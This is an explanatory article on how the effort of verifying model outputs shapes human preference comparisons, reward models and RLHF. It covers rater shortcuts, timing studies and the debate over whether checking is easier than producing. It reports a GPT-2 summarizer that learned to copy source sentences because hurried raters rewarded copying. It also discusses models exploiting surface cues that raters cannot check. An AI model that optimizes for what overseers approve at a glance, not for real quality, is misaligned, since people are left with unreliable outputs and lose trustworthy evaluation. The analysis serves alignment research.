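# How the effort needed to check a model's output shapes human preferences and reward models

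## How human comparisons train a model, and where checking comes in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its writing. People compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will pick, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the second model predicts people will prefer. The method suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for success, such as summarizing an article or giving advice. Its results depend on what people notice when they compare outputs. Some faults are obvious at a glance, but finding others can take an hour of research, and people who skip that research still have to choose an output.

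### The summarizers that learned to copy

OpenAI ran into this problem early, when it trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on choices made by paid raters (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). Two of the tasks were to continue a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and the model did well on these with only 5,000 comparisons. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and for these the team collected 60,000 comparisons.

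Most raters were freelancers working through the contractor Scale AI. Each saw a text with four candidate summaries and picked the best. According to the instructions, a good summary accurately stated the important points and made sense on its own, and a bad one included information that was not in the text. The instructions did not mention copying.

The trained model still copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. On Reddit, it opened with the post's first three words in 28% of summaries, but in only 0.2% when the post began with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello". GPT-2 also skipped greetings before the training, so the raters' choices may not explain this. A majority of three raters preferred the model's summary to the human-written reference summary on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The only method raters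 preferred to the trained model was an even simpler baseline that copied the first three sentences of the text. It won 55% of the votes against the model on Reddit and 60% on news.

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 sometimes copied even before it was trained on human comparisons, and the copied summaries were true, so raters who penalized inaccuracy rewarded copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset from the model trained on comparisons and found 26 accurate on Reddit and 29 on news. For a version of GPT-2 trained on the reference summaries instead, the counts were 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and mixed up names.

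That explains why the model started copying, but not why raters preferred copied summaries to the references. When a reference is accurate, a copied summary has no advantage in accuracy. A rater who had checked both would have had to choose on other grounds, chiefly whether each one covered the important points, and the researchers thought the references did that better. OpenAI's 2019 post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, says outright that the researchers disagreed with their raters.

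OpenAI's other explanation is that raters wanted to work fast and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." A rater can confirm in moments that a sentence appears in the source, but to judge whether a summary covers what matters, the rater has to read the whole text, decide what matters in it, and compare the summary against that. This shortcut was hard to catch in time because labels had to come back within about 30 minutes so that training could continue. By the time the contractor had identified a poor rater, some of that rater's choices had often gone into the reward model.

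This is an inference from outcomes, since nobody reported measuring what the raters looked at. Agreement figures give it modest support. Two of the authors repeated a sample of the raters' four-way choices. On the cheerful-story task, an author and a rater agreed 44% of the time, which falls between the rates for two raters (38%) and two authors (62%). We would expect that pattern if raters applied the authors' standard with less care. On Reddit summaries, an author and a rater agreed 38% of the time, less often than two raters (46%) and much less often than two authors (61%). The raters seem to have shared a standard of their own there, although the author-rater figure has a margin of error of 5 points either way, so chance could account for part of the gap.

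The speed explanation is also more convincing for Reddit than for news. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) supervised their raters much more closely and found that simple copying did poorly on Reddit. But the raters still preferred the opening sentences of news articles to the reference summaries, sometimes with good reason, because a reference omitted a key point or added facts missing from the article.

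### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Most later work follows the same steps as the 2019 experiment, starting with a model that already writes fluent text. Developers usually train this model first on examples of good answers, a stage that OpenAI's main 2019 summarizer skipped.

The model receives a prompt, x, and produces two or more outputs. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four at a time to spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. Pairs are more common today. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book about RLHF, describes several current ways of collecting preferences: professional raters mark their preference on a scale of five or eight points, chat applications show users two answers and ask which is better, and visitors to the public site Arena vote between models. Developers often reduce a graded preference to a win or loss before training.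 Many also use comparisons made by AI models, and the mix used for the latest systems is not public.

Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

To turn a pile of wins into a score, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. Each output y gets a score r(x, y), and the chance that a rater picks one output over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

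P(rater picks y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With equal scores the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 3 makes it 95%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds. Because the formula uses only gaps, adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their survey of the statistics, that we can therefore never learn from comparisons how good an output is in absolute terms.

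The scores come from a reward model. This is normally a language model whose final layer, which would predict the next word, has given way to one that produces a single number. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average over all comparisons of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the reward model already scores the chosen output far above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected output higher. The larger the loss, the more the comparison changes the scores. The rater contributes only the choice of output to this calculation, so a choice made after ten minutes with the source text has the same weight as one made after a five-second glance.

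In the last step the language model, which researchers now call the policy, trains to produce outputs with high scores. It doesn't chase the score alone. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the quantity to maximize, averaged over prompts and outputs, is

r(x, y) − τ · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to output y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model. The average of that logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL coefficient τ, which Ziegler and colleagues wrote as β and Liu and colleagues write as τ, sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it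 in one test, the output became strings of disconnected words. For the summaries, they set τ to 0.1 on news and 0.03 on Reddit.

This trade-off has an exact solution. The best possible policy takes the starting model's probability for each output and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ)

Dividing by a small τ greatly amplifies a mild preference. Suppose raters pick a copied summary over a paraphrase 60% of the time, only because copying is quick to confirm. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the score gap is log 1.5, or about 0.41. With τ at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of copying by 1.5 to the tenth power, which is about 58. A model that used to copy in one summary out of twenty would then copy in three out of four. With τ at 0.03, the factor is about 740,000, and the model would almost never paraphrase.

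That is an illustration, not a reconstruction of what happened in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores, and in a test where they could calculate the optimum, training of the usual length stopped well short of it. Still, the illustration shows how a mild preference among raters can become a near-universal pattern in the trained model's output.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method by rearranging the formula for the optimal policy so that τ · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] replaces the reward model's score. The policy then trains directly on the same comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry loss, so a choice made at a glance affects it just as it would affect a reward model.

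### What the rater would have said, what the rater said, and what the model learned

None of these steps requires the rater to be right. To see where things can go wrong, it helps to keep three quantities apart.

The considered judgement, R\*, is the verdict a competent rater would reach after doing all the relevant checking. It is an ideal that nobody observes in most projects. The dataset instead contains the judgements that raters actually give. The learned score, r, is the reward model's prediction of those judgements, including for outputs no rater has seen. In the Reddit case, the authors' own careful reading is the nearest thing available to R\*, but it is a rough stand-in, since two authors picked the same summary only 61% of the time. The judgements the raters gave favoured copied sentences, and the trained model followed the score learned from them.

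Raters depart from the considered judgement when they cut corners, and Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many have a reason to, because they earn a fixed amount per example. They add that a shortage of time or attention can have the same effect as hiding part of the evidence. A rater who has the full article but reads only its first paragraph knows no more than one who was given only that paragraph. Casper, Davies and colleagues treat such lapses as fixable, and distinguish them from tasks that people judge badly even with complete information and plenty of time. For those tasks, R\* reflects the judgement of a more capable rater than the project has, so asking the current raters to slow down will not produce it.

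The learned score can depart from the raters' judgements too. A reward model sees a limited number of comparisons and may latch onto features that happened to go along with winning. More data of the same kind helps with this, in that the score comes to predict the raters better. But it then predicts their shortcuts better as well. A reward model that forecast the 2019 raters perfectly would have given high marks to copying. (How much of R\* one can recover from partly checked comparisons is a question with its own theory.)

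The gap between R\* and the raters' choices is easy to miss because the usual test of a trained model can't detect it. Developers show the model's outputs to raters and count how often the raters prefer them. If those raters take the same shortcuts as the ones who supplied the training data, they will prefer a model that exploits the shortcuts. Ziegler and colleagues saw this danger in their own results and called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who trained it. The policy's 96% score against the reference summaries shows that it learned what raters would pick, but the researchers could tell whether its summaries were any good only by reading them.

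One could try to screen the choices before training. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether a rater gives the same answer when an item is repeated, or when only its wording or position changes. They draw on sixty years of survey research. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever stands out, and time pressure encourages snap judgements. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from existing datasets, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

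Consistency checks are good at catching people who answer at random, but much less useful for catching people who always take the same shortcut. A rater who always picks the copied summary, for example, would pass. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look perfectly reliable while measuring something other than what the researchers intended.

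### Hard to check, or open to disagreement

Verification effort is the time, skill and access to sources needed to establish whether an output meets the intended standard. The same output can be easy to check against one standard and hard to check against another. A rater needs a few seconds to see whether a summary's sentences appear in the original post, but has to read the whole post to see whether the summary leaves out the main point. The effort also depends on who is checking. A programmer may spot a faulty loop immediately, while someone who doesn't code could spend an afternoon without finding it.

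Raters can contradict each other either because outputs are hard to check or because the raters really disagree. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, separate noise, which comes from mistakes, inattention or unclear instructions, from signal, which comes from differences in people's beliefs and experience. They place tasks on a scale from counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document, which has one right answer, to deciding whether a remark is sexist, where raters have to draw on their own views and reasonable people will differ.

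Their scale measures subjectivity, not effort, and the two can vary independently. Counting Susans in a 900-page document is tedious, yet nobody who finishes the count carefully will dispute the total. Choosing between two four-line poems takes a minute, but further study won't make everyone choose the same one. A practical way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether raters would agree if they all did all the checking. Their answers would converge if they had disagreed only because checking took too much effort. Disagreements over taste or values would remain, leaving more than one considered judgement to learn from.

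More time, expertise or better tools can help a rater find a hidden error, but they will not settle whether a short answer is nicer than a long one. When raters differ in taste, developers have to decide whose preference the model should follow, or let it adapt to different users. Casper and colleagues consider it a basic flaw that the standard method fits a single reward function to people with different tastes, so the majority's preferences prevail.

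*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines disagreement in two datasets in which several raters judged each pair of answers. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and noted every likely cause. Length was the most common, in 38% of sampled pairs in the first dataset and 44% in the second. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32%, ambiguous requests in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. The paper notes that errors "can be difficult to detect" and that raters may differ over how much a known error matters, so even the error category mixes missed faults with differences of opinion.

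On this evidence, most visible disagreement among raters is about preferences rather than checking. Developers who treat all of it as carelessness will discard information about what people want. The standard reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested came close to doing this, because they favored one response about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed.

The 14% and 24% figures don't measure how often raters miss errors, because the researchers started from pairs on which raters disagreed. If every rater overlooks the same false claim, or favours the answer that looks better sourced, they all agree and the pair is left out of the sample. High agreement can hide a bad measurement. Kraus and Kroll illustrate this with an old story about researchers who classified television programmes by violence and worked so hard to make their coders agree that *America's Funniest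 Home Videos* landed in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The raters of Reddit summaries in 2019 agreed with one another more often than with the people who had written their instructions, and counting disagreements among the raters would not have revealed the rule they were apparently using.

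## Which outputs are cheap to check and which are costly

Many outputs take far more effort to check than the Reddit summaries of 2019 did. A proper check takes anywhere from almost no effort to days of work, and two answers that look alike can be at opposite ends of that range.

### Where the time goes

Studies that timed people suggest that the effort of checking depends heavily on how much material they have to search. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers to check short biographies written by language models against Wikipedia. The average biography had 110 to 155 words and 26 to 41 separate facts, depending on the model. Each biography cost $4 to check, which at the freelancers' rate of $15 to $25 an hour covers 10 to 16 minutes of work, or well under a minute per fact.

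Checking takes longer when the evidence could be anywhere on the web. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators checked 1,952 claims from chatbots' answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. Each annotator spent about three minutes per claim, or 34 minutes for an average answer of 11 claims. Having all three check an answer costs about $85. The researchers had already done much of the searching, and annotators looked through at most ten pages per claim. None of the pages were PDFs, because long documents would have cost too much to read. After all this, 29% of the claims were still unsettled.

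For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 recent novels for pleasure. Each reader checked five AI-written summaries of a novel, claim by claim, which took about 11 hours and paid $200. Each claim took roughly five minutes, not counting the time spent reading the book. That included explaining the verdict and quoting evidence. One reader could tell right away whether a claim was true but struggled to find a passage that proved it.

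Price is a poorer guide to checking effort than time. The novel readers took longer per claim than the Japanese annotators but cost less ($1.65 versus $2.50), because the readers earned about $18 an hour and the annotation firm charged about $50.

How hard a claim is to check depends on the type of claim as well as the length of the source. A claim that the source contradicts outright is easier to reject than one that depends on several passages, or on something never happening. Kim and colleagues classified 205 false claims and found that half took indirect reasoning to refute. One summary described a mother confronting a character over a stolen manuscript. The novel has no such confrontation, but only someone who has read all of it can be sure. Niwa and colleagues had the same problem with claims that something had not happened, so they had annotators mark such a claim as supported if none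 of the collected pages mentioned the event. People can also miss subtle errors when the source is short. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), Subbiah and colleagues used summaries of short stories, and their annotators found all the easy errors but only 37.5% of the hard ones.

Omissions are even harder to catch, because a rater can't find them by checking only the sentences in the output, however carefully. The novel readers often complained that summaries left out important events and themes, which they could notice because they knew the books.

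Some checks also require a specialist, sometimes in a very narrow field. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied the long, cited reports that AI research tools compile from many sources. In a pilot, a doctoral student who specialized in training language models was slower and made more mistakes when checking a report on document retrieval, a neighbouring topic. A single hard claim could take hours to check, and a report could contain hundreds of claims. In the main study, doctoral students checked reports on questions from their own research and correctly judged 60.8% of the test claims hidden in them. Four out of five test claims contained a planted error, so if the students recognized every sound claim, they missed about half of the errors.

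Shorter texts can also take experts a long time to check. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) report that ten specialists spent more than 120 hours on 200 assessments of short literature summaries, or about 36 minutes each, including the time to score each summary and explain the scores.

A program can remove nearly all of the effort of checking an output when it can settle the question by itself, as it can with a word limit or a known numerical answer. An AI fact-checker can't settle the question in the same way, because its verdict may be wrong. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) tests SAFE, which splits an answer into facts and runs five web searches on each. SAFE took 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer, and its verdicts matched the majority of three human checkers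 84% of the time.

Finally, some outputs can't be fully checked when they are rated, however much effort the rater makes. A rater comparing two forecasts of next year's interest rates can examine the reasoning, but has to wait a year to learn which was closer. Even then, if a forecast called an outcome "70% likely", a single result is weak evidence of whether 70% was the right probability. Advice is also hard to check because the person who follows it never sees what the alternative would have led to.

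### The same summary, checked against a page and a book

Suppose a rater has to check a 150-word summary that makes ten claims. The total time is roughly

reading time + (number of claims × minutes per claim) + time spent looking for omissions

A rater who reads 250 words a minute can read a one-page, 500-word source in two minutes. If it takes half a minute to find the sentence behind each claim in a summary and compare the two, checking ten claims takes five minutes. With one more minute to think about what the summary left out, the full check takes eight minutes and costs less than $3 at $20 an hour.

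Suppose the source is instead a 90,000-word novel, about the average length in the study by Kim and colleagues. Reading it takes six hours. Checking the ten claims at five minutes each takes another 50 minutes, and checking for omissions adds ten minutes, which is probably too little. The total is seven hours, or $140, for a summary that looks exactly the same to the rater.

Few projects would pay for that, so suppose the rater has only five minutes and one of the ten claims is false. With the one-page source, the rater can read the page and check six claims. The detection probability, d, which is the chance that the rater notices an error when there is one, is then 60%. With the novel, the rater can check only one claim, so d is 10%. Even 10% is generous, because the pace of five minutes per claim comes from people who already knew the book.

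Most of the time needed to check a summary of a book goes to reading the book, which a rater has to do only once. A rater who checks five summaries of the same novel spreads the six hours of reading over all of them, so each summary takes a little over two hours. Kim and colleagues avoided this reading time by hiring people who had already read the books. Developers can also break a book into parts that raters check separately.

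### What people do when a full check is too much

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, took precautions that many annotation projects skip and still got poor results. After three pilot studies, they asked 124 crowd workers to check short AI-written highlights of hotels against the hotels' descriptions. The workers were native English speakers with good approval records, and a bonus for careful work raised their pay from £8 to £12.60 an hour. Each worker marked any words in ten highlights that contradicted the description, went beyond it or took it out of context. Two of the ten were attention checks, including one that described views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai.

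Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, and many marked correct text as wrong. Experts at the travel company trivago reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32 of them. The problem was worse with longer descriptions. The researchers suspected that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the text marked it as wrong, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the browser's search function.

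This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. A rater can doubt that a Dubai hotel has a view of New Jersey without searching the hotel's description, so the 24% figure probably reflects attention more than length. Pairs of workers also agreed poorly about which words were wrong, and their agreement was slightly lower on the shorter descriptions than on the longer ones. If the researchers are right, though, long sources lead raters both to miss errors and to reject true statements that are slow to confirm. The second effect would give copied text another advantage over paraphrase.

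Recent work on book-length sources has mostly tested AI models as checkers. *LongNovel* (2026) contains 600 test summaries of passages from Chinese and English fiction, with the passages running from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens (word pieces). Half the summaries contain errors, so guessing would score 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 75.5% on the shortest passages to 67% on the longest, while DeepSeek-v4-flash rose from 78.5% to 83%. The longest set has only 100 summaries, and the margins of error are about nine points either way, so chance could explain much of both changes. Some AI models can evidently still check summaries of longer sources. The study provides less evidence about human checkers. Two annotators reviewed 204 summaries and agreed closely, but they saw each faulty summary beside a sound one, and the differences would have shown them where to look.

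Experts also check selectively. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), peer reviewers of scientific papers described looking up only some of the citations. "I don't have time to review every reference paper," one explained. They concentrated on citations that the paper's argument depended on, such as those for the gap in earlier research that it set out to fill. In the Japanese fact-checking data, checking only the quarter of claims that directly answered the user's question would reduce the time per answer from 34 minutes to about nine. However, the background claims that would go unchecked contained errors about as often.

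### How much checking is worth the time

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple model of how long a sensible person would check an AI draft. Suppose that an error, if there is one, takes κ minutes to find on average, and that each further minute of looking has the same chance of finding it. After V minutes of checking, the detection probability is

d = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

If κ is five minutes, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors and ten minutes finds 86%. Each extra minute finds fewer errors than the last, so at some point the checker should stop.

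To find that point, let q be the chance that the draft contains an error, c the minutes somebody loses later if the error gets through, and R the minutes it takes to fix if the checker finds it now. One more minute of checking finds an error with probability q · e^(−V/κ) / κ, and each find saves c − R minutes. Checking should stop when the expected saving has fallen to one minute, which gives

V = κ · ln[q(c − R) / κ]

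When q is below κ / (c − R), it is best not to check at all. For example, a draft might have a 10% chance of containing an error that takes ten minutes to fix now but would waste ten hours later if missed. If κ is five minutes, the best check lasts about 12 minutes and catches roughly nine in ten such errors. If κ is an hour, as it might be for a long report, the checker does best to skip the check, even though the error is just as likely and would waste just as much time.

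The model assumes that the checker cares about c. A rater who earns a fixed amount per comparison loses nothing when an error gets through, so the model implies that this rater should not check at all. Real raters have other reasons to check, such as pride in their work and, for some, a supervisor. The exact formula also depends on an assumption about how quickly people find errors. When Lijo tried other assumptions, the logarithm no longer gave the best checking time.

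Lijo tested part of the model in an experiment with AI reviewers rather than people. The reviewer, a Claude model, checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and could look up the figures one at a time. Some briefs contained one planted error. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors when allowed one lookup, 48% when allowed three, and all of them when allowed nine. In another part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer missed no errors. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and missed an error in nine. The prompt also stated the penalty for each lookup and each missed error, and Lijo warns that the results are not direct evidence about people.

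Lijo takes human checking times from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Experts took 404 minutes to complete a task and 109 minutes to review a completed one. The review time is how long graders spent, which may differ from how long a review takes at work, and it comes without any measure of the errors they missed.

### Output types compared

The table lists common types of output, roughly from least to most effort to check. "Untimed" marks entries based on reasoning about the task, not measurement.

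| Output | What a full check involves | Measured cost or error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Format and length limits | Counting words or matching a pattern, which a program can do | Untimed, but close to free |
| Short factual answers | Finding a reliable source that was correct at the relevant date | Min and colleagues: under a minute per fact against Wikipedia. Niwa and colleagues: 3 minutes and $2.50 per annotator per claim on the web |
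| Final answers in mathematics | Comparing with a known answer or, without one, solving the problem again | Untimed, but instant with an answer key |
| Code with tests | Running the tests, then reading the code for anything they don't cover | Untimed. The tests themselves need little or no human time |
| Code without tests | Working out what the code should do in every case, then reading it closely or writing tests | Untimed |
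| Informal proofs | Following each step and filling in the steps that the author skipped | Untimed. Needs a specialist for advanced work |
| Summaries of short sources | Reading the source, comparing each claim and looking for omissions | Schmidtová and colleagues: 24% of crowd workers passed attention checks. *STORYSUMM*: annotators found 37.5% of hard errors |
| Summaries of long sources | The same, after hours of reading | Kim and colleagues: 5 minutes per claim and $40 per summary, by people who had already read the book |
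| Cited research reports | Opening the cited sources, checking that they support the claims, and searching for contrary evidence | Lozano and colleagues: 36 minutes per short medical summary. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues: hours for a hard claim, and 60.8% of test claims judged correctly |
| Advice and forecasts | Checking the facts and reasoning now, then waiting for results | Untimed. The wait can last years |
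| Long agent runs, in which a model takes many actions by itself | Reviewing the finished work as well as the actions that led to it | Untimed. Lijo, from GDPval: 109 minutes to review finished professional work |

The order in the table is rough. A short factual answer can be very hard to check if the fact is obscure. Code's position depends on whether it has good tests, which is one reason developers have put so much effort into training on unit tests and proof checkers.

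### Is it easier to evaluate work than to produce it?

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in a 2022 post, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, that evaluation is easier than generation. If this holds, people can use feedback to train models on tasks they could not do themselves, because they only have to recognize good work.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei gives the example of sudoku puzzles, which take a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Wei also cites websites like Instagram, which take a team of engineers years to build, though anybody can quickly see whether they work.

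John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks the principle that checking work is easier than doing it appeals to people because they consider an unrepresentative set of problems. Its defenders often cite sudoku and other problems in NP, a class that computer scientists define by how quickly a solution can be checked. These problems are widely believed to be harder to solve than to check. They can't show that problems in general are quick to check, because NP includes only those that are. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that a refrigerator or a keyboard may be worse than it could have been in ways that the buyer never notices. If buyers can't judge even these goods well, they should expect trouble when they delegate harder work to a machine.

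Defenders of the principle that checking work is easier than doing it have two good replies. Hidden flaws in a refrigerator count against the principle only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than finding the flaws, and for nearly everyone it would not be. A buyer can also reject work that is too hard to check and ask for something simpler.

The top rows of the table support Leike's claim that checking is easier than producing. Counting words or running tests with a program takes far less effort than writing the text or the code. GDPval also gives some support, since reviewing a piece of professional work took about a quarter of the time needed to produce it.

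The case that checking is easier than writing is much weaker for summaries of books. Readers who knew the novel needed more than two hours to check a summary of a few hundred words. No one timed them writing one, but it probably wouldn't have taken much longer. Reports with citations may be even harder to check relative to writing them, because the writer can stick to familiar sources and topics, while the checker has to deal with whatever the report covers. The gap can be extreme when the writer doesn't care about accuracy. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that checking a false news article with an AI agent cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating it.

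How hard code is to check depends on what is being checked. Wei is right that anyone can see whether a website loads, but a security hole in the same website may escape a professional. In a talk titled *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that people would struggle to evaluate an entire codebase written by a model because they are not good at finding subtle bugs, but would find it much easier to confirm a bug that another model had pointed out. That seems right, and it fits the timing studies, where searching takes much of the time. But the claim is a good deal narrower, because confirming a reported bug does not show that the rest of the code is sound. Leike also left open, in a 2022 post, how much easier evaluation would be for code that the reviewer isn't allowed to run.

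So Leike's principle holds for many kinds of output and probably fails for some that matter, as Wentworth says. For training on human comparisons, however, the relevant measure is how long checking takes, not its ratio to the time spent producing the output. A 109-minute review is much shorter than a 404-minute task, but still far longer than most raters can spend on a comparison. Raters also can't send the work back, as a buyer could. If they have five minutes and the check takes two hours, they will have to choose mostly based on things they haven't checked.

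## How raters judge what they do not check

Lijo's trade-off between the time spent checking and the cost of a missed error also applies to a rater who compares two outputs. A check is worth making when

chance that it changes the choice × value of getting the choice right > cost of the time

Checking claims lowers the hourly pay of raters who are paid per task. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowd workers 30p to score a pair of answers. Median pay came to over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than a minute and a half on the request and both answers. Taking three more minutes to look up one claim would have cut that worker's hourly pay by about two-thirds.

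The value of avoiding a wrong choice depends on the project and the rater. Suppose avoiding one is worth £1 to a rater, because of an accuracy bonus or simply conscientiousness, and the rater's time is worth 20p a minute. The table applies these figures to one doubtful claim. Its checking times for the web and the novel are roughly those from the fact-checking studies.

| Where the evidence is | Time to check the claim | Cost to the rater | Checking pays if the chance of a decisive error is above |
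|---|---|---|---|
| One-page source | 30 seconds | 10p | 10% |
| The web | 3 minutes | 60p | 60% |
| A novel the rater has already read | 5 minutes | £1 | Never |

If a claim has a 20% chance of being wrong, the rater should check it against a one-page source, but not if checking means searching the web or a novel. If the model improves and the chance falls to 5%, even the 30-second check against the one-page source isn't worth doing.

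Finding an error matters in a comparison only if it changes which answer the rater chooses. A rater who already prefers the first answer gains nothing from confirming that the second contains a mistake. Raters therefore have less reason to check when comparing answers than when proofreading, where they can fix each error they find.

Few raters explicitly calculate whether checking is worth the effort, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people who work with AI roughly weigh that effort against the benefit. On that view, an AI's explanation of its answer makes people less likely to accept mistakes only if it makes checking easier.

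*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) applies the same trade-off to an employee who hands tasks to an AI and chooses how hard to check the results. In the model, a more accurate AI can lead some employees to check so little that their employer ends up worse off, even though nobody is lazy or misinformed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a related result by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

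People seem to start checking again after they see an error, but not for long. In the user study *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised AI agents whose work sometimes had a hidden defect. Right after a task that had visibly failed, they resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect, they resolved only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

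People also overlook rare errors when looking takes almost no effort. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted photographs of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. Students who knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, and the miss rate fell as cancerous cells became more common. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate slightly, because a majority vote amplifies whatever individuals do more than half the time. Spotting a cell is very different from checking a paragraph, but the result suggests that when errors are rare, raters need stronger evidence before calling something an error, as well as having less reason to look.

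### When a surface cue is a good substitute

A rater who does not check an answer can still do better than guessing by relying on surface cues, which are features visible at a glance, such as length, confident tone, formatting or the presence of citations. These cues help if good answers tend to have them.

Suppose that 80% of answers with citations are correct, but only 60% of answers without them are. A rater compares one of each and cares only about correctness. In 32% of such pairs only the cited answer is correct, and in 12% only the uncited one is. In the remaining 56%, both answers are right or both are wrong. A rater who always picks the cited answer therefore makes a wrong choice in 12% of pairs, compared with 22% for a rater who picks at random.

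The cue also reduces the value of checking. If avoiding a wrong choice is worth £1, a complete check is worth 22p to the coin-tosser and 12p to the rater who follows the cue. At 20p a minute, 12p pays for only 36 seconds of work, so picking the cited answer is a sensible policy for almost any rater.

Judging answers by a cue such as citations, instead of checking them, stops being sensible when the cue no longer tracks quality. If models start adding citations to every answer, and only 60% of those answers are correct, preferring cited answers is no better than choosing at random, because all the answers have citations. A rater who has stopped checking cannot notice the change.

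In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested two cues, stated confidence and length. Participants saw a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, and the instructions for the trivia questions told them not to look anything up, so they had to judge mostly from the text. With the models' ordinary explanations, they did only a little better than chance: given one correct and one incorrect answer, they would rate the correct one higher about 60% of the time. The models' own internal probabilities would be higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time.

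The researchers then had the models write explanations at three levels of confidence and three lengths. Participants believed "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. They also believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of confidence. The extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their success rate on the same measure was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, a difference that chance could explain.

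Stated confidence was more useful. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants separated right from wrong answers better than they had with ordinary explanations. People tend to believe confident answers, which helped them when the model sounded confident only if its internal probability was high. However, these participants were judging correctness, and people may prefer an answer for other reasons.

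### What an overall score leaves out

Hosking and colleagues asked how much errors of different kinds affect people's overall opinion of an answer. They collected 900 answers from four language models and from human-written references. The requests were to summarize a news article, write a product description or explain how to do something. One group of crowd workers gave each answer a score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each answer had any of ten types of error:

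- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting like a person or offering things a chatbot can't do
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring instructions on format or length
- irrelevant material
- false statements
- misrepresenting information given in the request, which the researchers call inconsistency
- self-contradiction

A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while false statements and inconsistency lowered it much less. Four types had no weight, probably because each occurred in fewer than 1% of the answers.

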